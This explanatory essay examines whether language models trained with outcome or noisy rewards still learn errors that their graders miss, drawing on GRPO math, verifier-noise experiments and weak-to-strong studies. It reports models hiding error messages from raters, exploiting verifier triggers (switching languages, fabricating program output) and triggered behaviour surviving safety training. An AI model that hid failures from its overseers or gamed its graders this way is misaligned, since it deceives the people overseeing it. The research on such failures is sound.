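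The total gradient may still be nonzero, because many versions of GRPO penalise the model for drifting from a reference model, including the one Chen, He and Zhao (2026) use in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*. That penalty depends on how far the probabilities have moved, not on whether a step is valid. Chen and colleagues also drop groups with equal rewards before each update, so those groups contribute no gradient at all.

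Groups of answers that all get the same reward can make up most of the training data. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained models to call external software tools. Only about 20% of the prompts produced answers with differing rewards. For the rest, the answers either all succeeded or all failed.

### Two groups of eight answers

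One valid way to answer "What is the largest $x$ for which $x^2 = 5x$?" is to rewrite the equation as $x(x-5)=0$ and take the larger root, 5. A faulty way is to divide both sides by $x$, which also gives 5. The division is invalid because $x$ could be zero, but losing the root 0 doesn't change the answer to this question.

In one group, all eight answers give 5, five by factoring and three by dividing. All eight receive the mean reward of 1, so every advantage is zero and the update does not correct the three that divide.

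In another group, six answers give 5 and two are wrong. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} = 0.433$, which gives these advantages:

| Answers | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 right, by factoring | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 right, by dividing by $x$ | 1 | +0.58 |
| 2 wrong | 0 | −1.73 |

Training reinforces the invalid division exactly as much as the factoring. Suppose the update multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by $e^{\eta A}$, where $\eta$ is a step size and $A$ is the advantage, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Factoring stays twice as common as dividing while the wrong answers disappear, so dividing grows from 25% of all answers towards 33%. A real network won't follow this rule exactly. For instance, the factor $1/|y_i|$ in the gradient favours the shorter of two answers with the same positive advantage, and leaving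 out a check makes an answer shorter.

A final-answer reward fails to distinguish a faulty step only where the step doesn't change the chance of a right answer. If the two wrong answers had also divided by $x$, the four answers with that step would have had an average advantage of −0.58, and training would have discouraged it. Other questions can also discourage the step. If we ask for the smallest $x$, dividing gives 5 while the right answer is 0, so the checker reveals the error. The errors that the reward leaves uncorrected are those that barely lower it on the training questions, which makes them more systematic than the mistakes of a verifier that errs at random.

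### Grading answers and grading steps

Outcome feedback grades the final answer, while process feedback grades each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two at DeepMind, using a model with 70 billion weights and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In the outcome training, the model wrote many solutions and then trained on ones that ended in the right number. This method was simpler than GRPO but, like GRPO, did not take faulty steps into account. Human raters afterwards checked the steps of solutions whose final answers were right.

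One of the solutions they found concerned a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The question was how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses six a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and multiplied six by 2 to get 12, which is the right answer.

For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them. The table gives the error rates for some of the training methods.

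| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer check | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then final-answer check | Vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Final-answer check | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome reward model's score | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

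The second and third rows give the cleanest test of the first view, because they differ only in the added final-answer training. That training reduced wrong answers by about two percentage points but did not reduce wrong steps among the right answers. Those wrong steps increased slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. The 19.8% in the first row is harder to interpret, because that model had also not trained on human solutions and the raters often disagreed. The first-row rate was 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

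The last row complicates the first view because a reward model can detect errors that its training labels do not reveal. Uesato and colleagues trained an outcome reward model on final-answer labels, which do not distinguish sound solutions from lucky ones. The model's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the final-answer labels. The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. When they used its score to choose which solutions to train on, wrong steps fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may depend on mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

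Six months later, OpenAI researchers published about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in solutions to harder competition problems (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*). They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. The picks were wrong on 21.8% of the test problems. On a separate set of recent science and mathematics exam questions, the error rate was 27.1%, compared with 36.2% for a reward model trained on final answers.

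Those two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models. They labelled the same solutions in three ways, using their large reward model in place of human raters. Step labels worked best, followed by the large model's labels for whole solutions, then final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between the last two to solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning, which the final-answer check counts as correct.

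They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to improve the model that wrote the solutions. Their results therefore show that step labels reveal more errors, but not whether training on such labels makes the errors rarer.

Human step labels are expensive, so later projects have looked for substitutes. According to *LeanPRM* (2026), *Math-Shepherd* rates a step by how often continuations sampled from it reach the right answer. This rating can again fail to distinguish a flawed step from a sound one. In our example, dividing by $x$ would get a good rating because it leads to the right answer. *LeanPRM* takes its labels from a formal proof checker and uses them to train a critic for written proofs.

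### Unsound solutions in newer models

Open models trained in 2025 still often reached right answers through faulty steps. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge solutions with correct answers from three models, and it found an invalid step in 20% to 40% of the solutions. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports 26% for one mathematics model, with Claude as the judge. These rates may be somewhat too high, because Ding and colleagues found that many judge models object to trivial matters such as an unsimplified fraction.

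They then trained a model with final-answer rewards. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers that came from flawed solutions stayed close to 30%, as the simple update rule predicts when sound and flawed solutions have equal advantages. Because accuracy rose, correct answers from flawed solutions became a larger share of all the model's answers.

Their remedy changes only the reward. A sound solution gets 1, a wrong one gets −1, and one that reaches the right answer but has a detected flaw gets 0. In the second group of eight above, the advantages become +0.90 for factoring, −0.30 for dividing by $x$ and −1.51 for a wrong answer. In the first group, where every answer was right, the three divisions now get −1.29 each. But if two of eight answers are right by a faulty step and the other six are wrong, the two flawed answers get +1.73. The model can therefore use shortcuts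 while it has no sound solution and lose them later.

With this reward, the share of flawed solutions fell during training, and accuracy on competition problems rose above that of the model trained with ordinary rewards. The experiment supports the first view's explanation, because the error became rarer once the reward distinguished it. In a preliminary trial that treated flawed solutions exactly like wrong answers, the gains came more slowly at first, which suggests that penalising these solutions too early slows initial progress.

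Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted the flaws in a small model's solutions that reached correct answers into six kinds. The most common was neglecting a precondition, as in dividing by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero. Another was testing a rule on a few cases and declaring it general. In a "miracle step", the right result appears without justification after a confused or failed derivation.

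To see where miracle steps come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without writing any reasoning and examined its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They consider memorised answers a likely cause. If so, a final-answer reward is especially weak here, because the model can pass the check without needing the derivation. When they trained with a reward that graded the whole solution against a marking scheme for each problem, miracle steps fell by 71%.

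Larger models also answered 32 questions on which all the small model's right answers had rested on unsound reasoning. GPT-5 had a faulty derivation in 4 of its 29 right answers and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The questions were chosen because the small model had reasoned badly on them, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, and both models have since been superseded. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models. The rate of faulty reasoning evidently varies across models even when the reward does not detect it.

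A model's written reasoning may also have little to do with its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 reasoning tasks with final-answer rewards. They cut its reasoning short at successive points to see whether its answer changed, and asked another model whether the reasoning alone was enough to determine an answer. After training, the reasoning had less influence on the answer in 19 tasks and was less sufficient to determine one in 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

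That exception fits the limit on the first view. On many of the other tasks, the model did about as well when Yu and colleagues trained it to answer without reasoning, so the reward depended little on the content of its reasoning. When they added rewards for both measures, the reasoning improved without any loss of accuracy, though neither measure checks whether the steps are valid.

Developers sometimes deliberately leave a model's reasoning ungraded. For example, OpenAI stated in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it keeps automated graders from seeing the model's chain of thought.

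*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment in which grading the steps of correct answers helped. Before training, the first error in the model's solutions came on average 66.5% of the way through. After ordinary GRPO on one set of problems, it came at 60.6%. A different training run first rewarded progress on sub-questions and then graded the steps of correct solutions. The second stage moved the first error from 63.8% to 70.3%, while accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. A later first error doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, but the final-answer reward could not have produced this change by distinguishing among correct solutions.

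Rewarding steps does not guarantee sound reasoning either. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small models' highest score for valid reasoning was only 0.60, reached when process feedback made up 90% of the reward.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Human graders can also lack the information to spot an error. Someone rating a software assistant, for example, may see its summary or log but not the commands it ran. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how much a system can learn from such a person's choices about what that person wants.

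Their model starts with a complete course of events $s$ and its return $G(s)$, which is the total value to the person of everything that happened. The person sees only an observation $o$, such as a log, and assigns a probability $B(s \mid o)$ to each course of events that might lie behind it. These beliefs form a matrix $B$ with one row for each observation and one column for each course of events. Multiplying $B$ by the list of returns $G$ gives the value that the person expects behind each observation. When comparing two observations, the person prefers $o$ to $o'$ with probability

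$$P(o \succ o') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\left[(BG)(o) - (BG)(o')\right]}},$$

where $\beta$ describes how consistently the person picks the better option.

The returns affect the choices only through the product $BG$. Suppose $G'$ is a list of numbers for which $BG' = 0$. In linear algebra, such lists make up the kernel of $B$. Then

$$B(G + G') = BG + BG' = BG,$$

so a person with returns $G + G'$ would choose exactly as a person with returns $G$ does. No number of further comparisons can tell the two apart.

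The converse also holds. The choice probabilities determine every difference between two entries of $BG$, so any other returns $\tilde G$ that fit the choices can change $BG$ only by adding the same constant $c$ to every entry. Each row of $B$ sums to one, so adding $c$ to every return has the same effect. Therefore $\tilde G - G - c$ must lie in the kernel of $B$. Theorem 5.2 in the paper by Lang and colleagues is this result with the added condition that $\tilde G$ is a possible return function, meaning that it comes from adding up rewards for individual states over time.

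A small example, adapted from theirs with invented numbers, shows the effect this ambiguity can have. An assistant has to install software and can run the installer normally or with error messages hidden. A successful installation produces the same log in both cases. A failed one produces an error message, or nothing if the assistant hid the errors. The log also shows nothing if the assistant never tried to install the software.

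| What happened | Log | True return $G$ | Other return $\tilde G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed, errors visible | Success | 10 | 4 |
| Installed, errors hidden | Success | 8 | 14 |
| Failed, errors visible | Error | −2 | −2 |
| Failed, errors hidden | Nothing | −6 | −6 |
| Never tried | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

On seeing a success, the person considers it equally likely that the errors were visible or hidden. On seeing nothing, the person gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.2 and no attempt a probability of 0.8. With the columns in the order of the table, the matrix is

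$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The true returns and the other returns both give the three logs expected values of 9, −2 and −1.2. The two sets differ by $G' = (-6, 6, 0, 0, 0)$, and this difference cancels in expectation because $0.5 \times (-6) + 0.5 \times 6 = 0$. With $\beta = 1$, the person therefore prefers an empty log to an error message 69% of the time under either set. Both sets are possible because we can assume that each outcome ends in a different state with its own reward.

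But the two sets of returns favour opposite behaviour. If the installation succeeds half the time, running it with visible errors has a true expected return of $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 4$, while hiding the errors has an expected return of 1. Under the other returns, these two values are swapped. A learning system that knew the person's beliefs perfectly and had unlimited comparisons could therefore still learn to hide errors.

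It might also conclude the opposite. The theorem shows only that the comparisons alone do not determine the true returns. A system's other assumptions, such as a preference for simpler reward functions, could still lead it to them. In another of the paper's examples, the only possible return function in the kernel is zero, so the comparisons fully determine the returns even though the person sees only part of what happened.

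More information can remove the ambiguity. If the person sometimes inspects the commands behind a successful installation, $B$ gains the rows $(1,0,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0,0)$. Multiplying them by $G'$ gives −6 and 6, so the two sets of returns now lead to different choices. The person who grades a patient's summary without seeing the original notes faces the same ambiguity, and more grades of the same kind would not remove it.

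### Errors that never occur in training

Ordinary training on existing text has a different gap. As in the copy task, it replaces the model's own tokens with the correct ones, so no term in the loss for a worked solution has a prefix that contains one of the model's own slips. Two models could give the same probabilities after every correct prefix but behave differently after a slip, with one going back to fix it and the other building on it. Their losses on this solution would be identical.

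Slips matter because a model in use continues from its own output, so small risks add up. If it assigns a probability of 0.995 to every correct token, its average loss is just 0.005, but it will write a 300-token calculation correctly only 22% of the time. The other 78% of the time, it produces a prefix containing an error, which training on this calculation never included.

The gap is narrower in practice than this suggests, since large collections of text include mistakes that people made and then corrected. Reinforcement learning narrows it further by having the model continue from its own tokens. *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) takes a more direct approach, starting the model's reasoning with a deliberate mistake and then giving a reward of 1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one. An attempt that recovered from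 the mistake could then earn a better reward than one that followed it to a wrong answer.

This works only for slips that turn up. A slip that a model makes once in 10,000 attempts appears in fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight. If it makes one answer wrong while the other seven are right, that answer gets an advantage of $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, the strongest penalty possible in a group of eight with pass-or-fail rewards. Some behaviour appears only under a condition that training never supplies, so it never receives even this rare penalty. In experiments on models with such behaviour, safety training without the triggering condition left the behaviour in place.

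## The case that models improve on errors the signal misses

The second view rests on two arguments. First, a model uses the same weights for every answer, so fixing an error that the signal reveals may also remove one that it misses. Second, a verifier that is often wrong can still give right answers more reward than wrong ones on average, and its mistakes may cancel out over many updates.

### One correction, many answers

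Suppose training takes a small step on answer $y$ to request $x$, with advantage $A$ and step size $\eta$. The step changes the weights by $\eta A \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of a different answer $y'$ to a different request $x'$ then changes by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \approx \eta A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

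If the two gradients point in similar directions, their inner product is positive, and penalising $y$ makes $y'$ less likely too. If they are at right angles, the probability of $y'$ doesn't change. If they point in opposite directions, penalising $y$ makes $y'$ more likely.

In the earlier example, a model solves $x^2 = 5x$ by dividing both sides by $x$. The checker catches this error when the question asks for the smallest root but not when it asks for the largest. Suppose the log-odds of dividing are the sum of a number shared by both kinds of question and a number specific to each kind. If all three numbers start at zero, the model initially divides half the time on both kinds.

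Only the smallest-root questions produce a useful reward. Plain gradient descent moves the shared number and the smallest-root number equally, because both have the same effect on the log-odds of dividing on those questions. When those log-odds reach −4, the model divides on 1.8% of smallest-root questions. The shared number is then −2, so the model divides on 12% of largest-root questions, down from 50%, although no reward penalised the error there. Without the shared number, that rate would have stayed at 50%.

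How much two errors share in a real network is an empirical question. Such sharing may explain why Uesato and colleagues' reward model could detect errors that its final-answer labels didn't reveal. Training on faulty steps that led to wrong answers may have helped it recognise similar steps that led to correct ones.

### A noisy verdict on average

Suppose a verifier passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones, at random. A right answer then has an expected reward of 0.90 and a wrong one has 0.30. In general, let $r$ be the true reward (1 for right, 0 for wrong), $\tilde r$ the verifier's reward, $\rho_0$ the false-positive rate and $\rho_1$ the false-negative rate. The expected reward is $\rho_0$ when $r = 0$ and $1-\rho_1$ when $r = 1$, and a single formula covers both cases:

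$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = \rho_0 + (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\, r.$$

The gap in expected reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to $1 - 0.30 - 0.10 = 0.60$ but stays positive. The added constant $\rho_0$ has no effect because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the amount of signal lost depends on how hard the question is. In a large group where half the answers are right, the advantages of right and wrong answers differ by 2 with a perfect verifier and by about 1.22 with this one. If only a tenth of the answers are right, the difference falls from 3.33 to 1.25. The same error rates therefore weaken the signal more on the harder question, where the model has more room to improve.

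Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into a prediction about training. Write $J$ for the gap $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$ and $p$ for the total probability that the model gives to wrong answers. In their simplified model of GRPO,

$$\dot p = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)} \, p^2 (1-p)^2,$$

where $\dot p$ is the rate of change of $p$ and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, however small $J$ is. If it is zero, nothing changes systematically, and if it is negative, right answers die out. On this account, random errors decide how fast the model learns and not where it ends up.

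Image classifiers provided an early and rather extreme example. In *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues took correctly labelled images of handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled copies of each. A random label is right one time in ten, so the right label made up about 10.9% of an image's labels and each wrong one about 9.9%. A network trained on this data still classified more than 90% of new images correctly.

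### Training on flipped test results

Plesner and colleagues tested the averaging argument by training Qwen3 8B, an open language model with about eight billion weights, to write short Python programs for 374 problems. Each problem had three unit tests, which run the program and compare its output with the expected one. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and with probability $p$ the researchers inverted all the test results for all 16. They made a new random draw each time the problem came up.

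Inverting every reward in a group turns its advantages from $A$ into $-A$, so the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

With 30% noise, the expected update has the right direction but only 40% of the size it would have without noise. The next table gives the share of tests passed on 90 other problems, scored without noise. The untrained model scored 0.487.

| Groups inverted | Best score | Average of two late evaluations |
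|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| 5% | 0.888 | 0.882 |
| 20% | 0.896 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.817 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.599 | 0.355 |

The model kept nearly all of its improvement with up to 30% noise. The estimates are less precise than they appear in the table. The 95% confidence interval for the late difference at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from using only 90 problems.

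When 50% of the results are inverted, they carry no information about correctness, yet the best score is above the untrained model's. This does not establish that the model learned to program from noise. The best score was selected as the highest that each run reached, while the average late in training was below the starting point, with very large differences among the four runs. The training signal also kept some information, because the noise did not affect the −0.25 penalty for responses without a block of code. Early in training, the model often ran out of space before it produced any code, so learning to finish could raise its score without making its programs any better.

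A smaller sweep in the same paper reports 0.781 with false-positive and false-negative rates of 50%. One coin toss decided whether the group's passes became failures, and a separate toss decided whether its failures became passes. Half the time, exactly one of these changes happened, so every program got the same reward and therefore zero advantage. These results come from a single random seed (the starting point for a run's random choices), so they add little to the main sweep.

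The arrangement of the errors mattered even at a fixed rate. With 10% noise, Qwen3 8B's best score was 0.891 when the noise inverted whole groups and 0.864 when it affected individual programs. A mistake about one program changes the ranking within its group. If one of eight answers is right, a perfect verifier gives it an advantage of +2.65. If the verifier also passes one wrong answer, both get +1.73, so the update reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right one.

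Some models tolerate less noise than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment that inverted the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were inverted, where $J$ is 0.4 and the simple theory predicts only slower learning. The survey also cites the experiments by Rad and colleagues, in which false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same $J$. One possible reason is that when most answers are wrong, false positives increase the standard deviation of the rewards more than false negatives do, and dividing by a larger standard deviation makes the update smaller.

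### An error that always passes

All of this assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. If the verifier always passes one kind of error but fails 10% of right answers, the gap for that error is $0.90 - 1 = -0.10$, so training favours the error over the right answer. If the verifier never failed a right answer, the gap would be zero, as it was for the answers that divided by $x$ in a group where every answer was right.

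The overall error rates can hide this. Suppose a quarter of the wrong answers are of the kind that always passes, and the rest pass 6.7% of the time. The false-positive rate is $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.067 = 0.30$, as before, and $J$ is still 0.60. Suppose also that each training step multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by $e^{\eta R}$, where $R$ is its expected reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If half the model's answers are right at the start, the share of each kind changes as follows, with time measured as $\eta$ times the number of steps.

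| Time | Right | Error that always passes | Other errors | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 0.60 |
| 3.5 | 72% | 25% | 3% | 0.90 |
| 14 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 30 | 17% | 83% | 0% | 0.98 |

The model improves at first because it stops making the errors that the verifier usually catches. Then the remaining error slowly replaces the right answers, while the average reward keeps rising. The false-positive rate climbs from 30% to nearly 100%, even though the verifier has not changed. Anyone who stopped at time 3.5 would have reported that the run succeeded despite an imperfect verifier.

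This calculation treats the three kinds of answer as separate, which the second view disputes. Because the answers share weights, updates that make the other errors less likely might also make the error that always passes less likely. The negative gap describes the direct effect of the reward, and the total effect depends on whether the effect through shared weights is large enough to outweigh it.

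### Random and systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested random and systematic verifier errors on the same task. They call an error random if, given whether the answer is right, it doesn't depend on the question or on anything else in the answer. A systematic error does depend on these, as when the verifier passes any answer that contains a certain word. A model can learn to produce that word, but it can't learn to trigger random errors.

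OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base were trained on arithmetic such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Both started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with an accurate verifier. Moderate random noise in the verifier slowed learning but hardly changed their final accuracy. Systematic false negatives usually had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejection. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that the language detector failed to recognize as English.

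Systematic false positives were worse. When the verifier accepted answers close to the right number, nearly every answer passed by about step 50 of 500. That left few differences to learn from, and accuracy stalled. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted errors by allowing them on only one side of the right number. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it produced a worse result, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

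The outcome also depended on which word triggered the verifier's error. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training. The model put "Certainly" in front of otherwise normal reasoning, but when the word was "python", it wrote a program it could not run and made up the output.

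To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to outputs containing the trigger. It is positive if those outputs are better than usual. They repeated the experiment with many three-token triggers. Frequent triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and frequent triggers with a positive one mostly led to a plateau.

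Their results for rare triggers support the second view. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage became rarer during training, even though the verifier passed every output that contained them. The model was learning from its other outputs to do the arithmetic properly, so it produced the triggers less often, along with the behaviour they were part of. Training can therefore remove an error that the verifier always passes, provided that the error is rare and goes together with mistakes that the verifier catches.

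These triggers were artificial and worked on every question, whereas many real blind spots are specific to a single task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming problems whose unit tests accept some wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the weak tests inflated the training reward, but accuracy on other problems hardly changed, and the undeserved passes did not become more common over 800 steps. A wrong program that passes one problem's tests is of little use on the next problem, so the model had no general trick to learn.

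A wrong answer key also produces errors that persist. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Zhu and Kang (2026), who replaced right answers in the key with the model's own wrong ones, thereby rewarding mistakes the model was already inclined to make. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the answers and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

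### Correcting for known error rates

If someone knows how often a verifier errs, they can allow for it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues propose two ways to do this. The backward correction solves the noise formula for the true reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}.$$

With rates of 0.30 and 0.10, a pass counts as 1.17 and a failure as −0.50. A right answer then averages $0.9 \times 1.17 - 0.1 \times 0.50 = 1$, and a wrong one averages $0.3 \times 1.17 - 0.7 \times 0.50 = 0$, as they would with a perfect verifier. This correction adds variation, especially when the denominator is small.

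The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $\rho_1$. It multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by $\rho_1$ if the answer passed and by $\rho_1 - 1$ if it failed, which are +0.1 and −0.9 here. The average multiplier is $0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$ for a right answer and $0.3 \times 0.1 - 0.7 \times 0.9 = -0.60$ for a wrong one. On average, training therefore pushes down the probability of wrong answers and doesn't directly push on right ones. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the expected update has the same direction as pushing right answers up.

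The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO removes any shift or rescaling when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Correcting the rewards before that step would change nothing, so Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after it.

A small language model rechecked a random sample of the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, which gave an estimate of the checker's false-negative rate during training. With the forward correction, four models scored between 1.4 and 2.4 percentage points higher on average over six mathematics benchmarks than with the checker alone. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average rose from 41.1% to 43.1%. Using the small language model as the only judge gave 29.6%.

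They also tested noise that violated their assumptions. The checker passed 20% of wrong answers, and it failed 5% of right answers in ordinary formats and 45% in unusual ones. The same answer to the same question always got the same verdict. A smaller Qwen model trained on these rewards without correction fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. The uncorrected model got worse even though right answers had a higher expected reward than wrong ones in every format, by at least 0.35, so a positive gap evidently does not guarantee improvement in a run of limited length.

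Neither correction can reverse a negative gap. In the earlier example, where the error always passes and 10% of right answers fail, the backward correction gives the error 1.17 every time and a right answer 1 on average. The forward correction gives the error +0.1 every time and a right answer 0 on average. Training still favors the error under both. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has tested either method against false positives that a model can learn to exploit. They also note that the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys even when it used the true error rates.

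### Strong students of weak teachers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a model learns from labels produced by a less capable model. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on correct labels to set a ceiling for comparison.

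Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied every one of the teacher's mistakes would recover none of it.

On language tasks such as classifying sentences, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2, several generations older. Adding a term to the loss that let the student keep its own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. That task is the closest of the three types tested to the grading used in reinforcement learning, so the weak result is a reason to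 be less optimistic in general. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reproduced the basic effect with open models in 2024, but found no variation on plain training that consistently improved it.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) worked out when a student should beat its teacher. Let $t$ be the truth, $w$ the weak teacher's labels and $s$ the student's predictions after training. Assume that the student minimises squared error, that it can represent the truth, and that any mixture of two functions it can represent is another one it can represent. Then $s$ is the closest point to $w$ in a convex set that contains $t$, and geometry gives

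$$\|s - t\|^2 \le \|w - t\|^2 - \|w - s\|^2.$$

The student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between them. If the teacher's squared error is 0.10 and the disagreement is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The student improves by failing to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Random mistakes are difficult to reproduce on new examples because they have no pattern. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the student can represent, it may learn them perfectly, and then the guaranteed improvement is zero. A more capable student can represent more patterns.

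### Gains from random rewards

Some experiments appear to show that models can improve even when the reward carries no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Plesner and colleagues say that Qwen models also learned from incorrect rewards.

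A random reward has the same distribution for right and wrong answers, so $J$ is zero. One explanation for why models can still improve involves clipping, the rule that GRPO uses to prevent large changes. Clipping stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once it has risen by more than, say, 20% since sampling, and it treats decreases the same way. Random advantages cancel on average within these limits, but Plesner and colleagues derive that the clipped objective pulls the probability back when it moves outside them.

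The pull is uneven for probable tokens. A token's probability can't rise by 20% from 0.9, because it would exceed 1, but it can fall by 20% and get pulled back up. An unlikely token can reach both limits. Random rewards may therefore strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in a style resembling computer code, and Shao and colleagues found that this style is associated with correct answers.

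The reply is that the model had probably seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 54.6% of the endings, while Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 3.8%. On a new benchmark that no model could have seen, only correct rewards led to stable gains. The original results also fit this explanation. The gains from random rewards mostly vanished on 2025 competition problems, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

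Contamination may not fully explain the gains. Gupta and Joshi describe a third group of results in which models outside the Qwen family also improved with random rewards, and the effect of clipping looked too small to explain the improvement. They consider the question open. On any of these accounts, the improvement comes from something the model could already do. Random rewards can make errors rarer if the model's strongest tendencies happen to be good, but they would presumably strengthen bad tendencies just as readily.

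### Research models and their graders

Some people expect, for the reasons above, that models trained to do research will become better at it than their graders. Most of a model's knowledge comes from the text it was first trained on, so the grades mainly have to select among things it can already do. Graders can check a proof without being able to find one themselves. Their random mistakes average out, and a model that learns to avoid careless reasoning in work they can check should also avoid it in work they can't.

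The weak point is the assumption that mistakes are random. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 98% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which nine leading language models, used as judges, amounted to only about two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Adding more graders of this kind mostly repeats the shared error. Human graders also have predictable weaknesses, and a model that can learn a scientific field can probably learn those too.

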